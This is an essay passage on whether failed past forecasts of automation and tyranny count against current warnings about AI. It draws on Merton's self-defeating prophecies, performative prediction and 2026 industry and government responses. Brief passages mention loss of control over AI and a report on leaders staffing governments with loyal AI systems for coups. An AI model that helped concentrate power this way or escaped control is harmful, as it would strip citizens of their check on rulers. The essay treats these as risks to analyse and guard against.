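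The bare claim that AI is different from earlier machines should barely change the figure, because earlier forecasters said the same about theirs. Friedrich and Brzezinski insisted that totalitarian dictatorship was historically new. The Ad Hoc Committee thought cybernation differed from industry as much as industry had from farming. Rifkin came closest to the present argument about AI's generality, thirty years earlier. He accepted that workers displaced from farms had once found factory jobs, and that factory workers had later moved into services, but argued that computers were now automating all three sectors at once, so most people would have no other sector to move into.

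A test of the claimed difference can change the figure. One such test is whether a computer can run a shop, keep a firm's books unaided or manage a hospital ward. In 1995 computers could do none of these. The results in 2026 are more mixed. OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks that no computer of 1995 could have begun, but hospital wards still need nurses.

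## Forecasts that helped to prevent what they predicted

Anyone who counts a missed forecast as evidence against the next one assumes that the forecast did not affect events. Laplace could safely assume this about sunrises, but people can read a forecast about themselves and change what they do. If they act on a warning and avert the danger, the warning turns out to be false even though they were right to heed it.

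The American sociologist Robert Merton gave an early example of a self-defeating forecast, one that comes out false because people acted on it, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses more miserable. Socialists spread this message, and workers saw how weak they were when each bargained alone, so they organised to bargain together. Merton thought this had slowed, and perhaps stopped, the developments Marx predicted.

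In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton described the opposite case. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The people who started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Someone whose warning did not come true has a similar excuse, since he can always say that things would have gone badly if nobody had listened.

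Merton showed how to check such claims. White trade unionists in the United States regarded Black workers as strikebreakers, so they excluded them from unions. Many of the excluded workers then did break strikes, because they had few other ways to find a job. In industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers, this strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which suggests that the exclusion had caused it. Such a comparison is seldom possible for a forecast about a whole country.

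### When a public forecast can still be right

If people react to forecasts, it may seem that no public forecast about them can be accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued something like this in 1928. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, showed that he was too pessimistic. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

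R(P) = P

Mathematicians call such a value of P a fixed point. Suppose machines would eliminate 60 of every 100 jobs if nobody expected it, and that for every two losses a forecaster predicts, people do enough to save one job. Then

R(P) = 60 − 0.5P

If the forecaster announces that 60 jobs will disappear, people save 30 and only 30 disappear, so he is wrong. If he announces 40, people save 20 of the 60 jobs and the other 40 disappear, so he is right. A forecast can therefore prevent some losses and still be accurate.

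Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* why a fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100. Forecast and outcome are equal along one diagonal. The line showing people's reaction runs from the left side of the square to the right, so it must touch that diagonal unless it has a gap.

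Politics often produces such gaps. Suppose parliament bans the machines only if the forecast is 50 or more, and a ban cuts the losses from 60 to 10. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 50 or more leads to 10 losses and any lower one leads to 60. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still match the outcomes on average by choosing his announcements partly at random. The forecaster could, for example, announce 50 about 22 per cent of the time and 49 otherwise. His forecasts and the outcomes would then both average about 49, but each forecast would miss by either 40 or 11. Perdomo warns that forecasts that meet this standard can be of very little use. The method also needs many repetitions, and a country is unlikely to automate its government more than once.

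Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that he has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe him. If people in the first example take him half as seriously, an announcement of 40 leads to 50 losses, and he should have announced 48. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

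A forecaster can avoid these difficulties by predicting only what will happen if nobody reacts. His prediction of 60 lost jobs is then right even if only 30 disappear, but nobody can check it directly. Most political warnings are predictions of this kind.

### A test for self-defeat

A missed forecast should be called self-defeating only if many people knew of it, those able to prevent the outcome cited it, their action was large enough to matter, and the outcome would otherwise have happened.

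The warning about the ozone layer helped to prevent what it predicted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments relied on this research when they agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and production later almost ceased. A simulation that NASA researchers published in 2009 showed that, without regulation, two thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065.

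The evidence for Merton's own example is weaker. Germany's Social Democrats wrote Marx's predictions into their programme in 1891, and the unions allied with them grew very large. But British unions would probably have grown without Marx, since they had founded their national congress by 1868, nearly twenty years before the first volume of *Capital* appeared in English.

#### The 1964 memorandum

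Newspapers across the United States reported on the Ad Hoc Committee's "Triple Revolution" memorandum, and Martin Luther King described the same three revolutions, in automation, weapons and human rights, in a sermon four days before his death. Congress also appeared to respond in August 1964, when it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther.

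But President Johnson had already called for a commission on automation in his State of the Union address on 8 January, ten weeks before the committee wrote to him. The commission also disagreed with the committee about the cause of unemployment. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), it mainly blamed slow growth in demand and concluded that machines eliminated particular jobs without reducing the total amount of work.

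The commission did recommend a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could find no other work, which was close to what the committee wanted. Congress never enacted the minimum income, and the public jobs programmes of the 1970s employed less than 1 per cent of workers. By the time the commission reported, unemployment had already fallen from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to about 4 per cent, helped by a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. The memorandum therefore meets only one of the conditions, that many people knew of it.

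#### Orwell's warning

Orwell has a much stronger reputation for having warned the world, and he intended *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a warning. A 1949 statement from his publisher gave the novel's moral as "Don't let it happen. It depends on you." Millions of people read the novel, and opponents of surveillance have cited it ever since. West Germans who objected to the 1983 census emphasised that the year 1984 was approaching. The novel may have contributed a little to the Constitutional Court's decision that December, which struck down parts of the census law and recognised a right to control one's personal data.

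Orwell's 1945 essay made a different forecast, that the atomic bomb might end the power to revolt. It failed because the bomb is of little use against rebels, which would have been true even if he had not written the essay. The novel also does little to explain why Europe's communist governments fell. Soviet censors banned it until 1988, although some people read smuggled copies, and the governments fell when soldiers and officials stopped defending them.

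#### The other forecasts

Rifkin's *The End of Work* comes closer to having helped prevent what it predicted. Michel Rocard, a former French prime minister who favoured shorter working hours, wrote the preface to the French edition, and France began moving to a 35-hour week in 1998. By official estimates, the change created about 350,000 jobs. That effect was real but tiny compared with the disappearance of most work, which Rifkin had forecast, and France had debated shorter hours long before his book.

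None of the other forecasts has a better claim to have helped prevent what it predicted. Westmoreland's prediction that the infantry would decline, for example, did not lead anyone to preserve it. Even if both Orwell and Rifkin's union leader were removed from the eight misses, Laplace's rule would give 12.5 per cent instead of 10.

### The responses of 2026

People responded much faster to warnings about AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

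They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the government needs to be involved because no single company can risk slowing down alone.

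On 3 September, the legislators behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace immediately, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

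Governments were less enthusiastic. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

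In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had voluntarily done to follow them. He also argued that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so it should not be treated as a roll of dice with fixed odds. In the terms of the job example, he was arguing that the forecast has an R.

#### Whether they address the right danger

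These warnings are well known, and people with the power to act on them have cited them. But the dangers Amodei listed in September were loss of control over AI, its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. None of these is quite the same as governments no longer needing their citizens. A safe, well-audited AI system could replace tax officials as thoroughly as a badly tested one, perhaps more thoroughly, because a ruler could rely on it.

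A slower pace would still help indirectly, by giving people more time to secure legal protections while they have the leverage to demand them. But there was little sign of a slowdown by early December 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. So if people never become politically dispensable, it will be hard to credit these measures with preventing it unless governments add much stronger ones.

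#### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, address the political danger more directly. They share Drago and Laine's fear that governments that live on taxes from AI will neglect their citizens. They propose a token tax, under which AI companies would pay a percentage of their sales of tokens, the units of text by which they bill for the use of their models. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, and the country where they used the AI would receive the money. The firms that supply the computing power would check the token counts.

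The case for finding new revenue is strong. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour:

largest share = w / (1 + εw)

Here w is labour's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 1 and labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the most the government can raise falls from 37.5 to about 9 per cent of national income.

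But a token tax would not make the government need its citizens. Suppose it pays an unemployed man $1,000 a month, and he spends $110 of that on AI services, including $10 in tax. The government gets $10 back, so it would save $990 by paying him nothing, and he has no work or other income to withhold. A token tax can fund his support, but it gives him no way to make the government keep paying. Irwin and colleagues seem to recognise part of this problem, since they want the tax passed before governments lose the incentive to pass it.

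They also overstate their comparison with oil states by including Oman, whose ruler spent oil money on welfare, among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Forethought proposes that AI systems should refuse unlawful orders. This is closer to the response the forecast requires, because it would preserve a check on rulers even after officials were gone, as long as rulers could not retrain the systems.

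### Warnings that bring the danger closer

A forecast can also hasten what it predicts. Merton gave the example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other, and the growing stockpiles help cause the war. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American research that led to the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the United States carried on and finished its own.

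Anyone who believes that the winner in AI will dominate the rest has a similar reason to hurry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi applies this to Anthropic, which tries to stay among the leaders and set an example of careful practice for its rivals to copy. thezvi thinks this also encourages those rivals to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best current practice is far from adequate.

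Forecasts can also teach rulers what to build. Heinz Guderian, who helped create Germany's tank divisions, read Fuller's work in the 1920s and later acknowledged its influence. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups explains how leaders could fill a government with AI systems loyal to them, and a would-be dictator could read it as easily as a legislator could. I doubt it would help the dictator much, because the appeal of obedient staff is already obvious to him. I think it is more useful to people designing safeguards, who need the details.

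A greater danger may be that warnings discourage resistance. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. If a forecast persuades people that nobody will resist, trackers won't resist either, while hermits may decide that they are needed. Wavering soldiers are mostly trackers. If they believe machines have made refusal pointless, they may obey even while the ruler still has too few machines to replace them.

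Forecasters may even gain by influencing the events they predict. Suppose a ruler has a 50 per cent chance of automating his police, and publishing a forecast moves that chance four fifths of the way towards the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this reaction drift. Suppose also that a forecaster is scored by the square of his error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. If he announces 50 per cent, he is exactly right about the chance and always scores 0.25. If he announces 100 per cent, the chance rises to 90 per cent and his average score falls to 0.10, so he does better with a less honest forecast. He would do equally well by announcing 0 per cent, which would cut the chance to 10 per cent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this conflict between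 honesty and a good score can arise under any of the standard rules for rewarding accuracy.

### Whether the misses are a reason to relax

Suppose an engineer warns a village every autumn that its dike will fail that winter unless the villagers repair it. They repair it each time, and after twenty years there has been no flood. A newcomer who counted twenty false alarms and cancelled the repairs would be ending the work that had prevented a flood. If earlier warnings about machines had likewise led people to prevent what was predicted, the failure of those predictions would be no reason to ignore the warning about AI.

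Most of the failed forecasts did not help to prevent what they predicted. They were simply wrong, like an engineer who warns that a sound dike will fail, so their failure still counts as evidence against later forecasts of the same kind. But that evidence is modest, and even a 10 per cent chance of harm can justify a precaution. If a flood would cost a village $1 million and a repair that prevented it would cost $10,000, the villagers should pay for the repair whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 per cent.

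Nobody can estimate the cost of precautions against AI so precisely, and slowing AI down could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Amodei, who wants to slow it down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.
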